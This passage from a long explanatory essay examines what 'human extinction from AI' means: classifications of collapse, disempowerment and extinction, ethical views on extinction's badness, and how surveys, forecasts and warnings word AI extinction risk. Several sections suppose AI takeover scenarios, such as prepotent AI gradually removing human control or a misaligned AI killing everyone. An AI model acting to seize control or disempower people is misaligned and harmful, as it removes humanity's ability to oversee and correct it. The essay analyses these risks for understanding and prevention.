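Even so, Jedlička's point about timing seems important. People would probably start losing jobs before governments could manage without them, so strikes and votes would still have some force when opposition began. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that countries that restricted AI would fall behind those that didn't. Organised resistance makes a permanent loss of control less certain, but it could also lead to a violent conflict over AI, which could itself be a catastrophe.

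### Collapse, disempowerment and biological extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki use a different classification, in which any of three outcomes is an existential catastrophe. In biological extinction, no living member of Homo sapiens remains. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and prosperous but can never regain meaningful influence over civilisation's direction.

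Sienicki and Sienicki's classification separates Kasirzadeh's collapse from the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, while the table has the same answers for both. But their classification puts all four of the table's scenarios without humans under biological extinction. It doesn't distinguish an empty planet from a civilisation of flourishing machines, because they assume that human extinction would end humanity's prospects.

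Sienicki and Sienicki describe two broad routes to these outcomes. In one, an AI-related failure or misuse spreads until nobody can stop it, and the resulting catastrophe leaves no way to recover. In the other, institutions hand more and more authority to AI until people have no realistic means of taking it back. They argue that each step needs its own evidence. For example, an AI might destroy every major institution without killing remote people who depend little on them. An argument for extinction would also have to explain how those people died.

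The three outcomes can overlap, so we can't work out the total chance of an existential catastrophe from their separate probabilities unless we also know how they are related. Suppose each had a 10% chance of happening. The total would be 10% if they could only happen together, about 27% if they were independent, and 30% if no two could happen together.

Sienicki and Sienicki also say that a low chance of recovery doesn't make a collapse irreversible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who define existential catastrophe by expected value, could call the same collapse an existential catastrophe as soon as it happened. So two people who agree about the facts and about value might still give different answers in the table's last column.

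### From one outcome to another

A table of outcomes at one date leaves out the order in which things happen. Humans might live under AI control for a thousand years and then die out. On Torres's loose test for successors, that extinction would become final only when the AI broke down too. But terminal extinction is permanent by definition, so no later event can bring us back to a row in which humans survive.

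Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe how a loss of control could come before extinction. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. They call it "unsurvivable" if it would create conditions in which humans can't survive. Every unsurvivable AI is prepotent, but a prepotent AI might be survivable, or become unsurvivable only later.

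Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI would probably be unsurvivable unless people took great care. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines can work on Mars. If AI kept changing the Earth without regard for these needs, it would probably make the planet uninhabitable for us eventually. The argument is weaker for an AI designed to protect those conditions. Critch and Krueger leave open how much care would be enough.

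Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a similar point in reply to Vermeer. If people permanently lost control, an AI would not have to kill everyone quickly, because it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is a good answer to the objection that a sudden massacre would be too difficult. But the AI would still have to maintain its own power supply and hardware throughout that time, as Vermeer's last requirement implies.

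Once an unsurvivable AI was in use, people could no longer prevent their own extinction, but they might all still be alive. In the table, this would be an existential catastrophe without any extinction, as would a regime under which people might live for millions of years. Critch and Krueger contrast this with an AI that leads to extinction even though people could have prevented it at every stage. If an existential catastrophe must involve a permanent loss, this second case might not count as one while people could still save themselves.

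It may also be impossible to say when humanity lost control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape its future. People could lose that capacity through many small decisions to delegate to AI, most of them reasonable at the time, so there might be no particular day on which an existential catastrophe happened.

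The table has no separate row for catastrophes from which humanity recovers. Suppose someone used AI to design a pandemic that killed seven billion people, and the survivors rebuilt a flourishing civilisation over the next three centuries. The answers to all three questions would then probably be no, as if the pandemic had never happened. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the number of deaths can't measure existential severity, since a large and healthy population could be permanently disempowered. Most people would still fear the pandemic far more than losing influence while living comfortably, even if only the loss of influence was an existential catastrophe.

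## Why ethical theories rank the three outcomes differently

A worldwide decision to stop having children would lead to a final extinction without anyone having to die early, whereas a pandemic from which humanity recovers would kill people early but not cause extinction. Which is worse depends largely on whether humanity's absence is bad in itself or whether only the way it comes about can be bad.

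Torres compares Going Extinct, the process of dying out, to dying, and Being Extinct, the state that follows, to being dead. A person may fear a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or may dread both. Nearly everyone accepts what Torres calls the consensus view, that human extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will.

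Ethical theories disagree about how bad a catastrophe is once the last person has died. On a graph of badness against the number of deaths, the line rises as more people die. At 100% of humanity, it levels off on an equivalence view, jumps on a further-loss view and drops on a pro-extinctionist view.

### Equivalence views

On an equivalence view, human extinction is exactly as bad as the process of Going Extinct. A war that kills everyone is worse than one that kills 99% of people only because it kills more people. In *La dictadura del futuro*, Mantella describes such views as treating the deaths of 90% and 100% of humanity as the same loss, but on Torres's account each additional death makes things worse. Equivalence views also imply that nothing bad would have happened if people died out because they freely chose not to have children.

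In 1967, the philosopher Jan Narveson argued that we have no obligation to keep humanity going. He reasoned from a "person-affecting" version of utilitarianism, on which something can be good or bad only if it is good or bad for somebody. On this view, we have reason to make people happier, but no duty to create extra people because they would be happy.

In 2017 Finneron-Burns made a similar argument about right and wrong, rather than good and bad. She used T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which roughly holds that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She accepted only the last two, because a contractualist objection has to come from an individual.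 People who never exist can't object, and the loss of civilisation isn't any particular individual's complaint.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume that merely possible people have no claim to come into existence, and that neither theory requires this assumption. If possible people did have such claims, a contractualist could object on their behalf to a voluntary extinction. But then every couple who decided against another child would seem to need a justification too. The burdens of parenthood might usually provide one, though it is hard to say to whom the couple would owe it.

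An equivalence theorist can still consider an AI takeover that killed everyone the worst possible catastrophe, since no catastrophe could kill more people. Torres, who accepts an equivalence view with some qualifications, adds that extinction might involve unusual suffering, because people could not comfort each other, as they do in other hard times, by saying that it isn't the end of the world. Scheffler similarly argues that knowing extinction was imminent would leave many people despondent and detached from much of what gives their lives value.

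Equivalence theorists might disagree about how bad it would be if a superintelligence killed everyone without pain or warning. Followers of Epicurus think that death can't harm the person who dies, so they would find little or nothing bad in this. Others think that death harms people by depriving them of the rest of their lives, so the AI would harm eight billion people. The second view seems better, but it means that people can suffer a loss without being around to notice it. The equivalence theorist must then explain why people who are never born don't also suffer a loss. The obvious explanation is that the dead were once real people with something to lose.

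### Parfit's comparison and Sagan's estimate

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater.

Deaths alone don't support Parfit's answer. With today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add only 80 million. But the 80 million survivors of the first war could rebuild, and humanity might then last for millions of years.

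The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 how many people that might be. He assumed that humanity would survive for another 10 million years with a steady population and an average lifetime of 100 years. That is 100,000 successive lifetimes, so a population of about five billion would give 500 trillion future people, or 62,500 for each of the eight billion people alive now.

Reaching Parfit's answer from this number requires a theory of value. On the Total View, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total value. A utilitarian who accepts this view, called a totalist, therefore counts it as a loss when a good life never begins, just as when a life is cut short. If the 500 trillion lives would have been good on average, the deaths of eight billion people are a tiny part of the total loss from extinction.

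The argument doesn't depend on the estimate being accurate. If humanity had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting as long as Sagan imagined, and otherwise had a negligible future, the expected loss would still be 500 billion lives, over 60 times the number of people killed in the extinction itself. Some longtermists use far larger figures, such as 10⁵⁸ digital people throughout the universe.

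For a totalist, it makes little difference whether people die out willingly. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

The disagreement also affects which risks to reduce. Suppose a government can remove either a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 80% of people, after which humanity would recover, or a 1% chance of extinction. Removing the risk of the recoverable catastrophe would prevent 640 million expected deaths, and removing the extinction risk would prevent 80 million. An equivalence theorist should therefore remove the first risk, but a totalist who accepts Sagan's figure should remove the extinction risk, because doing so also preserves five trillion expected future lives.

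The person-affecting reply is that if humanity dies out, none of Sagan's 500 trillion people will ever exist, so nobody misses out on anything. Multiplying the number by a thousand wouldn't change this, because there would still be no one for whom the outcome was worse. Mantella accepts this reply, and also worries that people can use the prospect of an enormous future loss to silence dissent and trivialise urgent problems. This is a reasonable political concern, but the estimated loss could be correct even if people misuse it.

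The reply has an awkward consequence in cases like Shiller's climate example, where the people who suffer would not have existed under a different policy. If their lives are still worth living, someone with a strict person-affecting view struggles to explain what was wrong with the policy. A totalist can explain this, but has to accept that failing to create happy people can be as bad as a massacre if there would have been enough of them.

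### Further losses besides happiness

People who reject the Total View can still think that Being Extinct is bad. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that humans are the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility for their actions, and that the moral universe would disappear with them. He concluded that we must not act in ways that destroy the future possibility of such life. As Mantella explains, Jonas thought we owe this to the "idea of Man" rather than to particular future people, so he didn't need to claim that anyone loses out by never being born. His argument also gives no reason to prefer 500 trillion people to a much smaller number who keep morality going.

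Another reason comes from Scheffler's idea that valuing something involves wanting it to persist. His examples of what would end with us include singing, dancing, close friendships, family celebrations and jokes. Other writers mention unfinished projects, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. According to Mantella, Torres agrees that it would be a pity to die out before completing the theory, but considers this a non-moral preference.

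These arguments don't show how large the loss would be. One person might regret the end of music as much as a few million deaths, while another might regret it more than all the deaths in history. Both would hold further-loss views, but only the second would need to treat extinction as a completely different kind of problem from other disasters.

In *On becoming extinct* (2002), Lenman argues that it doesn't matter from an impersonal perspective exactly when humanity disappears. He thinks people can still reasonably want successors who will remember them and their work. That gives us a reason to care about the next few generations, but not necessarily about people ten million years from now.

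### Pro-extinctionist views

Many people think it would be wrong to have a child who would certainly live in agony, yet see no duty to have a child who would be happy. The simplest explanation is that an unhappy child would have a complaint, whereas a child who was never born would not. But if future suffering counts against continuing humanity and future happiness doesn't count for it, this explanation seems to favour dying out.

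The philosopher David Benatar defends a related asymmetry in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argues that pain is bad and pleasure is good for those who exist, but that where nobody exists, the absence of pain is good while the absence of pleasure is not bad. On this view, non-existence has no drawbacks, whereas every life has some. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm and that people should stop having children.

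An equivalence theorist can accept that the missing pleasures of an empty world aren't bad, since nobody is there to miss them, but ask why the missing pains are good when nobody is there to enjoy the relief. Unless Benatar can explain the difference, an empty world looks neutral, and his argument doesn't show that it would be better.

Other pro-extinctionists start from a general pessimism about life or from the state of the world. The nineteenth-century German pessimists Philipp Mainländer and Eduard von Hartmann thought that suffering pervades existence. Others can point to current conditions, such as the 735 million people who are malnourished or the estimated 50 million in modern slavery, though their argument would weaken if those conditions improved. Some environmentalists think the rest of nature would be better off without us.

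One outcome can be better than another without being good. In a comment at Daily Nous, a reader of Torres's survey pointed out that a question about whether a world without humanity would be good could be about either whether such a world is good in itself or whether it is better than one with people. The philosopher Simon Knutsson thinks that an empty world is the best possible world but wouldn't call it good.

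Very few pro-extinctionists want anyone to kill people. Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only a dying-extinction, in which people stop having children. He even allows that the last generation's lives might be so miserable that it would be justifiable to create some new people to make the decline more gradual. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement also rejects any method that causes suffering or shortens lives. The Gaia Liberation Front, which advocates killing everyone for the sake of the biosphere, is a rare exception.

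Torres has some sympathy for all three kinds of argument, believes that suffering counts for more than happiness, and thinks that the world is very bad. These views are hard to combine with an equivalence view. If continuing to exist would be bad on balance, then Being Extinct seems better than the alternative, which is what pro-extinctionists believe. Torres could avoid this conclusion by expecting the world to improve, or by giving some weight to the value of humanity itself.

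### Replacement, dying out and survival in a bad future

If a misaligned AI killed everyone and left nothing of value behind, most people in all three groups would agree that the killing was terrible. They disagree more about cases where successors flourish, people die out willingly, or humans survive in a bad future.

A totalist may accept terminal extinction if our successors fare well enough. Suppose an AI killed all eight billion of us, and 500 trillion conscious successors then lived in place of the 500 trillion future humans Sagan estimated. Even if we count each death as the loss of a whole life, the successors' lives would need to be only 0.0016% better than ours to make up for the deaths. A totalist could still oppose the takeover because nobody could be that confident about the successors, or because the same successors might arrive without the killing. But the view that killing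 people violates their rights, whatever the benefits, is not part of totalism.

An equivalence theorist would object to the massacre however well the successors lived, but not to a generation freely choosing to have no children, whether or not machines replaced it. Whether those machines were conscious would not matter in itself. The distinction between terminal and final extinction therefore has little moral importance on this view, although the presence of successors might comfort the last humans.

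Someone who values Homo sapiens for its own sake has a reason to object to any replacement of the species, even a peaceful one that everybody wants. Jonas's argument is less protective of the species, because moral agents would still exist if the successors could take moral responsibility.

Benatar's argument gives no reason to welcome conscious successors. If they could feel pain, coming into existence would presumably harm them, as he thinks it harms us. A final extinction would end these harms more reliably than a terminal one, at least if no other sentient creatures remained. Many transhumanists would consider replacement by unfeeling machines a disaster, but it should trouble Benatar much less, provided the humans had died out voluntarily.

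Existential catastrophes that people survive produce another reversal. The future victims of a cruel dictatorship that lasts a million years will exist and suffer, so a person-affecting theorist can count what happens to them. That theorist may therefore think the dictatorship far worse than a quick extinction, which would harm only the people alive at the time. A totalist might regard Cremer and Kemp's billion years of modest, equitable life as an enormous loss, even though nobody living then might have a serious complaint.

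The label for a view can depend on what "humanity" means. If the term includes posthumans, a totalist who hopes that they will replace us holds a further-loss view, since the extinction of both them and us would be a huge loss. Torres argues that if "humanity" means only Homo sapiens, this person is a pro-extinctionist. Pro-extinctionism is the view that our absence would be better, so the label fits someone who thinks that Homo sapiens should die out, as Shiller does. It fits less well for a transhumanist who merely expects that outcome or doesn't mind it.

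### What people say when asked

Parfit's prediction about most people was roughly right. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They replaced Parfit's 99% with 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then judged whether the greater difference in badness was between no catastrophe and 80%, or between 80% and 100%. Anyone who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

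The researchers randomly divided the main study's 1,251 British participants among five versions of the question. In the plain version, 213 of 257 people gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of those 213 (23%) found extinction uniquely bad. One version replaced humans with zebras, and another had the catastrophe sterilise people instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. The last described a utopia that would follow even if 80% of people died, but not if humanity went extinct.

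The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and the plain and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students. They also gave those two versions to 71 people, recruited mostly through effective altruist channels, who said that reducing existential risk was their most important cause. These are the percentages who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking:

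| Participants | Plain | Zebras | Sterilisation | Long-term reminder | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 77% |
| People focused on existential risk | 86% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 95% |

The increases among the public and the students were all statistically significant, except for sterilisation in the American sample. The increase among people focused on existential risk was not significant, and that group was small and far from typical.

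Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. They suggest that more people might find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected carefully, partly because participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to hold that view. The utopia result suggests that the quality of the future matters to people. But the reminder supported only the view that extinction is uniquely bad. A fairer test of reflection would also remind some participants that people who are never born can't miss anything.

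Answers to the question also don't distinguish equivalence views from modest further-loss views. With eight billion people alive, the 80% catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and killing everyone adds 1.6 billion deaths. Someone who thinks humanity's absence is as bad as another four billion deaths would put the second difference at 5.6 billion, so they would still call the first difference greater. They think Being Extinct is bad, but their answer would place them among those who don't find extinction uniquely bad.

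Later research suggests that many people may be in this position. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) extended the work to China and asked about priorities, but did not repeat the three-way comparison. In two American surveys and one Chinese survey, between 66% and 70% of participants said extinction within the next century would be bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good. On average, participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one but tended to consider both bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying.

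Study participants still didn't give extinction the overriding importance it has for many totalists. When 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another study, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value did not lead participants to give extinction risk higher priority. They may have been unsure how to apply the training, or may have cared more about people who are suffering now.

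*Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports a preference that fits Frick's view but that totalism can't explain. People preferred a future with one million people at a time for 300,000 years to one with a billion at a time for 300 years, even though total population and happiness were the same. But both futures are human, so we can't infer from this result whether people would feel the same about a long future for our successors.

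## What surveys, forecasts and public warnings about AI count as extinction

Most published figures for the risk of human extinction from AI cover a broader set of outcomes. AI researchers have mostly estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment. Ord's often-quoted 1 in 10 is for existential catastrophe, and forecasters have also estimated the chance of disasters that would leave most people alive. Two estimates of 10% may therefore refer to different events.

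### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

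This event includes any terminal extinction that AI causes, with or without a successor, and one kind of existential catastrophe that people survive. It differs slightly from existential catastrophe. If AI led to flourishing conscious machines peacefully replacing Homo sapiens, a respondent who took the wording literally would have to count it, though a totalist might welcome the outcome. A permanent dictatorship run by a few people with AI might not count, because some people would still have plenty of power.

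The answers don't show how much of the risk is extinction. Someone who says 10% might think that extinction has a 9% chance and survival without power a 1% chance, or the reverse. But a consistent respondent can't think extinction alone is more likely than the two outcomes combined, so the answer is an upper limit on their probability of terminal extinction, and therefore of final extinction. A journalist who reports that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of human extinction is presenting that upper limit as an estimate.

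AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, that about 10% replied, and that 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. The median for the combined event was now 10% and the mean 18.3%.

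The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but opinion probably moved much less. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so many say 5% or 10%. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general question gave at least 10%, which left the median at 5%. In 2024, 51% did so across three versions of the question, which raised the median to 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

The 2024 sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

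### How far the wording moves the answers

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of three versions of the question, which allows a fairly clean test of how wording affects the answers. They also asked everyone about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| What participants estimated | Number of answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
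|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

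The 100-year limit excludes some ways the event could happen, so the answers should have been lower, and they were. The version about control is also narrower than the general one, since AI might cause extinction while fully under the control of someone who wanted to kill people, but it got slightly higher answers. Chance could explain a gap of four percentage points in samples of this size. If the gap is real, a likely explanation is that people find an outcome more believable when the question includes a cause.

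The mean answer to the question about long-run effects was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general question. This is odd, because two features of the long-run question should push its answers up. It seems to cover more than the others, since extinction is only an example of something extremely bad, and it tells participants to assume that the machines will exist. The format may explain the lower figure. Participants had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so they couldn't raise the chance of disaster without lowering the chance of something else.

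Grace and colleagues point out that the answers to the four questions are fairly close, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes participants had in mind were extinction or comparable disempowerment. They may be right, but every version included the word "extinction", so participants could hardly avoid thinking about it.

No version of the question asked about extinction alone, so the survey can't show how much the disempowerment clause adds to the total. Turning these figures into a probability of terminal extinction requires knowing that amount. AI Impacts could easily find out by asking a random half of its next sample about extinction alone.

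A different complaint is that the subject of the question influences the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that this way of asking promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. A separate study described by Portfolio offers some support. More than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, though, because a person can think that extinction has a 10% chance and still be more worried about deepfakes, particularly if they expect the deepfakes next year.

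### The same words put to other people

Survey results can vary much more with who is asked than with how the question is worded. In 2019, other researchers asked 524 people who had published at two machine learning conferences about the "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" option. According to Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts rounds of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

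*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a much larger gap. Before a public event at Harvard, audience members answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40% to 60% band. The study attributes the gap to several causes, including the self-selected audience, the two years that had passed, a choice of bands instead of a free answer, and an added remark about "unimpeded" development. The audience is probably the main cause, since people who attend an event about AI risk tend to be worried about it already. But these figures can't show how much of the 45-point gap between the medians comes from each cause.

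*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the question as AI Impacts worded it. The models learned from text in which people discuss this risk, so their agreement with researchers is weak evidence about the risk. The paper also shifts between terms, since the models estimated the probability of extinction or disempowerment and the title calls this existential risk.

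### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, separated extinction from lesser disasters. Its participants included 88 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on questions about the near future, as well as specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology. For the tournament's purposes, humanity was extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. A catastrophe was an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. These are the median probabilities that AI would cause each by 2100:

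| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The same people answered both questions, so the difference between the columns comes from the event they were forecasting. AI experts thought a catastrophe four times as likely as extinction, and superforecasters thought it between five and six times as likely. The difference between the rows comes from who answered. For extinction, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. In this tournament, then, the estimates depended even more on which group answered than on whether the question was about losing a tenth of humanity or nearly all of it.

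The experts' 3% is imprecise. Grace and colleagues cite a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%, so a different group of similar experts might easily have given a median close to the 10% in AI Impacts' latest round.

The tournament's definition of extinction is close to terminal extinction, but its cut-off would count four thousand survivors on a few islands as extinct, although they might be numerous enough to recover. Few AI scenarios seem likely to leave just a few thousand people, so the cut-off probably changes the estimates very little. The larger difference from AI Impacts is that the tournament doesn't count disempowerment. If eight billion people were living comfortably under permanent machine rule in 2100, the answer to both of the tournament's questions would be no.

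The catastrophe question doesn't correspond to any of the three categories. A pandemic that killed a billion people would count even if civilisation recovered within a generation. Other surveys use even lower thresholds. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage by 2030, and a single bad hurricane can cause that much damage. Grace and colleagues also mention a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% of whom agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The 36% is the share of respondents who thought such a catastrophe plausible, not the probability that it will happen.

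The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them how likely an existential catastrophe was by 2100. It defined this as extinction or a collapse in which world population stayed under one million, or world output under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The organisers chose participants for their disagreement, so neither figure represents experts in general. Unusually, the definition can be applied without any view about what makes a future good. However, it leaves out a rich and populous world that has permanently lost control to AI, the outcome many writers on disempowerment fear most.

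In spring 2026 the institute asked again about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Such a disaster could leave more than seven billion people alive, but Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article introduces the survey as the best attempt to answer whether AI will kill us all.

### Ord's 1 in 10 and questions about value

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. Torres correctly reports this as a figure for existential catastrophe, not for extinction alone. Ord doesn't divide that figure among extinction, collapse and dystopia. He thought each of his estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three.

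Ord may be no more pessimistic than the AI experts, even though his figure is 10% and theirs is 3%. If he thought that humanity would die out in three of every ten AI catastrophes, his probability of extinction would also be 3%.

*Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on the EA Forum, reports a survey of people working on long-term AI risk, 44 of whom replied. The survey came closer than any of the others to asking only about existential catastrophe. Respondents estimated the chance that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been. The median estimate was 20% for this happening because of too little technical safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

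The wording doesn't require anyone to die. A respondent could count a pleasant world that lasted for billions of years if a far better one had been possible. One commenter on the post was surprised that the results ranked about fourth highest against some 15 earlier estimates. The broad wording might explain some of the high answers, but so might the worries of the respondents, who had chosen to work on the problem. The survey gives no way to separate these explanations.

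### The warnings of September 2026

Individual researchers' recent warnings are much more explicit about extinction than the surveys are. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%.

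This is an estimate of terminal extinction within a set period, and it is clearer than most of the survey questions. But the summary above the article changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four and makes the same probability a much more alarming claim.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, also accepted a figure of 10% for the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as calling it "not an unreasonable estimate", just after he said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. An interviewer proposed the figure to him, so it should not be treated as the result of a calculation.

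Higher figures often come with conditions that people leave out when they repeat them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% but gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the danger, his overall probability would be 35%.

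Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at at least 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and acknowledges that safety researchers are overrepresented. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some well-informed people are frightened, but they don't show how many are.

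Headlines can also present a warning about one outcome as a warning about another. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a leading safety researcher who sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Such a loss of control would be permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, but the headline refers to extinction.

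### Public statements and official reports

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't specify whose extinction, but nobody seems to have doubted that it meant humanity's, and the natural reading is terminal extinction. It gives no probability, so people who put the risk at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in two could both sign it. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war makes the meaning slightly less clear, because almost all pandemics, and probably most nuclear wars, would leave survivors.

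The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement mentions extinction in its introduction, at the end of a list of concerns, after economic obsolescence, disempowerment, and the loss of freedom and control, but not in the demand itself. Someone who considered extinction far-fetched could still sign because of the other concerns, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people expect AI to kill everyone.

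*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is much less ambiguous. It argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, every human will die. That would be terminal extinction, but not final extinction on Torres's loose test, because the AI would still exist. The thesis is conditional, so a reader could accept it and still put the chance of extinction at 5% if they were confident that governments would prevent anyone from building such a system. Torres reports that Yudkowsky himself puts the probability of annihilation above 95%.

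Official reports tend to use the term "loss of control". The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, used it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report added that some experts took seriously outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. In that account, loss of control is the cause, and terminal extinction and disempowerment are two possible effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites literature on both, including a RAND report on extinction risk from AI and a paper on near-term disempowerment. It also cites Lavazza and Vilaça's paper on artificial descendants.

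Pollsters use vaguer language. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 American adults for Politico in mid-September 2026. Of those surveyed, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. The Blaze sums this up by saying that more than half believe AI could "wipe out humanity". But respondents could have taken destroying humanity to mean killing everyone, wrecking civilisation or making people less human. A "moderate" risk also doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

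### Where successors would fit

Neither the survey questions above nor the 2023 and 2025 statements mention successors. This omission probably makes no difference for most respondents, because they are imagining a disaster, but it matters for people who expect machines or posthumans to replace humanity.

Suppose a researcher is 60% confident that everyone will eventually choose to upload, and thinks this would be wonderful. If she doesn't count uploads as human, she should tell the AI Impacts survey that the probability of human extinction is at least 60%, and she will appear to be one of the most alarmed people in the field. If she does count them as human, she might answer 1% and appear relaxed, even though her expectations and values are the same.

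The question about long-run effects is even harder for her to answer, because it gives human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and she considers this particular extinction extremely good. She could sensibly put her 60% at the good end of the scale, but then her answer wouldn't show whether she expects any humans to be left.

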